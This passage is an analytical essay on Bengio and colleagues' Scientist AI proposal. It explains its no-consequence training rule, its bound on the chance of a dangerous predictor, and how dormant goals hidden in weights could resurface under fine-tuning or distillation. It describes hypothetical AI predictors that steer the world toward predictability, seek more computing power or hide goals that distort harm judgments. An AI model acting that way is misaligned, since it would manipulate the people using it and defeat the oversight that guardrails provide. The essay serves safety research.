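Suppose the three-weight models A and B are now predictors whose output f stands for a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ), so an output of 0 means 50 percent. If the correct answer to every query is 50 percent, both models are at the exact minimum of the loss, although A still contains its idle weight of 5.

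Models A and B give the same correct probability for every query until new data change the correct probability for (1, 0) to 90 percent. The correct probability for (0, 1) stays at 50 percent. With the usual loss for probabilities and a learning rate of 1, one step on (1, 0) raises a from 0 to 0.4 in both models, so both now give 60 percent for that query. For (0, 1), model B still gives the correct 50 percent, but model A gives 88 percent.

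The bilingual model that kept its Korean is a rough counterpart among language models, because it was also trained toward a single correct probability for every possible next token.

### Training that ignores consequences

Because training will stop short of the minimum, Bengio and colleagues ask how likely it is to produce a dangerous predictor. Their main rule is that nothing in training may reward, penalize or select a predictor based on what happens when people use its answers. This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world results and choosing between saved versions of the predictor by their accuracy after release. A system selected for accurate forecasts could benefit from making the world easier to predict, or from persuading people to give it more computing power. The Scientist AI would train on a fixed set of past data. It could still learn to predict the effects of its answers,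 but no reward would depend on those effects.

The formal version of the rule uses symmetry. If the prior treats two possible futures alike, swapping them must not change how training proceeds. In the paper's example, a number moves one step left or right at a time, and the released predictions partly influence its direction. A predictor that respects the symmetry between left and right must push as hard to the left at 3 as to the right at −3. So it can't steer the number toward 5, which would mean pushing right at both places. It could still steer toward 0, because 0 is its own mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit of the rule.

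This formal rule describes each update as a step from one function to another. In a real network, the next function also depends on the weights, so the rule would have to apply to the weights too to cover dormant structure.

### The bound

The paper's main theorem limits the chance that, at any given step, training has produced a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose excess risk (defined in the previous section) is above the designers' threshold:

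P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Bengio and colleagues group all the predictors that random initialization could produce into narrow bands with about the same loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Whatever band the trained predictor is in, the chance that it is dangerous is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands can't be higher. For example, if at most one predictor in a trillion is dangerous in any band, and training raises the share at most a thousandfold, the chance of a dangerous result is at most one in a billion.

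The reason to expect a small R_shell is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compared this to winning at Go by luck. If one move in 100 is good enough and a game takes 100 such moves, random play wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. In the 2026 paper's example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If the errors were independent and each had a 1 percent chance, the probability would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

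But errors in a neural network aren't independent, because the same weights help answer many queries. A change to one shared weight could lower thousands of harm estimates at once. Bengio and colleagues present their figure as an illustration and don't assume independence in the theorem. They also note that dangerous predictors might not be rare if the relevant errors lie in directions that barely change the loss.

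The case for a small C_bad is that training has no signal pointing toward danger, so it could favor dangerous predictors only by accident. The paper's appendix allows for such accidents through gradients, the curvature of the loss and the state of the optimizer. In practice, neither C_bad nor R_shell can be computed directly. A search that found many dangerous predictors in one band would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but a search that found none wouldn't prove it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

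### The reply about inner optimizers

Bengio and colleagues reply that "an implementation-level inner optimizer in Q's weights" is dangerous only if it shows in the system's explanations or shifts many predictions in a coordinated way. An auditor could find it in the explanations. The bound supports their reply by making coordinated shifts away from the posterior unlikely, as these would raise the loss.

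This is a good reply for a predictor whose weights stay fixed. It doesn't require anyone to read the network's hidden beliefs, which the authors admit they can't fully do. They also acknowledge that a predictor may have knowledge in its hidden layers that never appears in its answers. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization with a podcast, Bengio similarly conceded that beliefs not expressed in natural language could remain hidden in the network, but he said that questions in natural language would still get honest answers.

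The reply works less well for a predictor that will be trained further. A dormant goal passes both tests now because it doesn't appear in any explanation or change any prediction, but it can still affect how the predictor responds to later training.

### Starting again from old weights

The bound covers every step of a training run that starts from random weights. If its conditions hold, it also covers a goal that goes dormant and resurfaces later in the same run. A new run that starts from a finished predictor needs its own values of R_shell and C_bad, and the original reasons for expecting these values to be small may no longer apply.

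Suppose one finished predictor in 1,000 contains a dormant goal, one in a trillion is already dangerous, and all have about the same loss. If the new training brings out the goal wherever it exists, about one in 1,000 becomes dangerous, so C_bad for this run would have to be at least a billion. The theorem would still be true, but it would offer little reassurance. The new training could do this without breaking the rule about consequences, since the step that misled model A used only an error on another query.

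Bengio and colleagues say little about such cases in their 2026 paper. They write that observations made after release may enter a larger dataset for "a subsequent training run", but don't say whether that run would start from new weights. They warn that their analysis wouldn't cover training the predictor through interaction with the world, with feedback on the results. Their discussion of scope, their conclusion and their appendices don't mention fine-tuning a finished predictor, distilling it or reusing its weights.

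These cases are likely to arise. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a Scientist AI would currently need retraining or fine-tuning to absorb new data. He also said that the mathematical guarantees require training from scratch and would be lost if LawZero fine-tuned existing models with the new objective. He was talking about today's language models, but the bound relies on random initialization, so fine-tuning an old Scientist AI raises the same problem. The 2025 paper's short-term plan is to build a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model, and the guardrail could retain whatever dormant structure that model contains.

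In the same 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest distilling a Scientist AI into narrower systems for particular sciences. As with any distillation, whether a hidden goal could reach those systems depends on their starting weights and on whether the goal shifts the predictor's probabilities. LawZero also hopes to build agents on the predictor, using the same neural network to choose actions and to judge their harm. If a hidden goal surfaced in that network, it could distort both the choice of action and the judgment of its harm.

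### What the same rules could do for later training

The proposal handles this problem better than ordinary fine-tuning does. The designers could use the same loss for every later training run, and the 2026 paper already requires that loss to give real weight to questions about harm. If a dormant goal began to distort the answers to those questions, the loss would penalize the distortion.

In the three-weight example, training on both queries would eventually correct model A. The new answer for (1, 0) requires a to be nonzero, and then (0, 1) can get its correct answer only if b2 is zero. Training would therefore remove the 5 that the old target had allowed. However, A would give wrong answers on (0, 1) for part of the run, and a larger network could keep other idle structure. The designers would therefore need to keep the old version in service until the new one had finished training and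 passed fresh tests.

They could also start every new version from random weights, since the proposal does not rule this out. The bound's original assumptions would then apply again, but each version would require a full training run.

The cost matters because critics already doubt that the plan is practical. Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, reports their objections that the method may be less sound in practice than on paper, and that it may arrive too late because frontier models are advancing so fast and are so expensive to match. A LessWrong post, *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, argues more broadly that a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. Bengio expects a training run to cost little more than it does today because the method can reuse existing network designs and most existing training techniques. But his estimate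 is for training one predictor, and retraining from scratch for every update would multiply the cost. A developer under competitive pressure would therefore have a strong reason to continue from the old weights instead.
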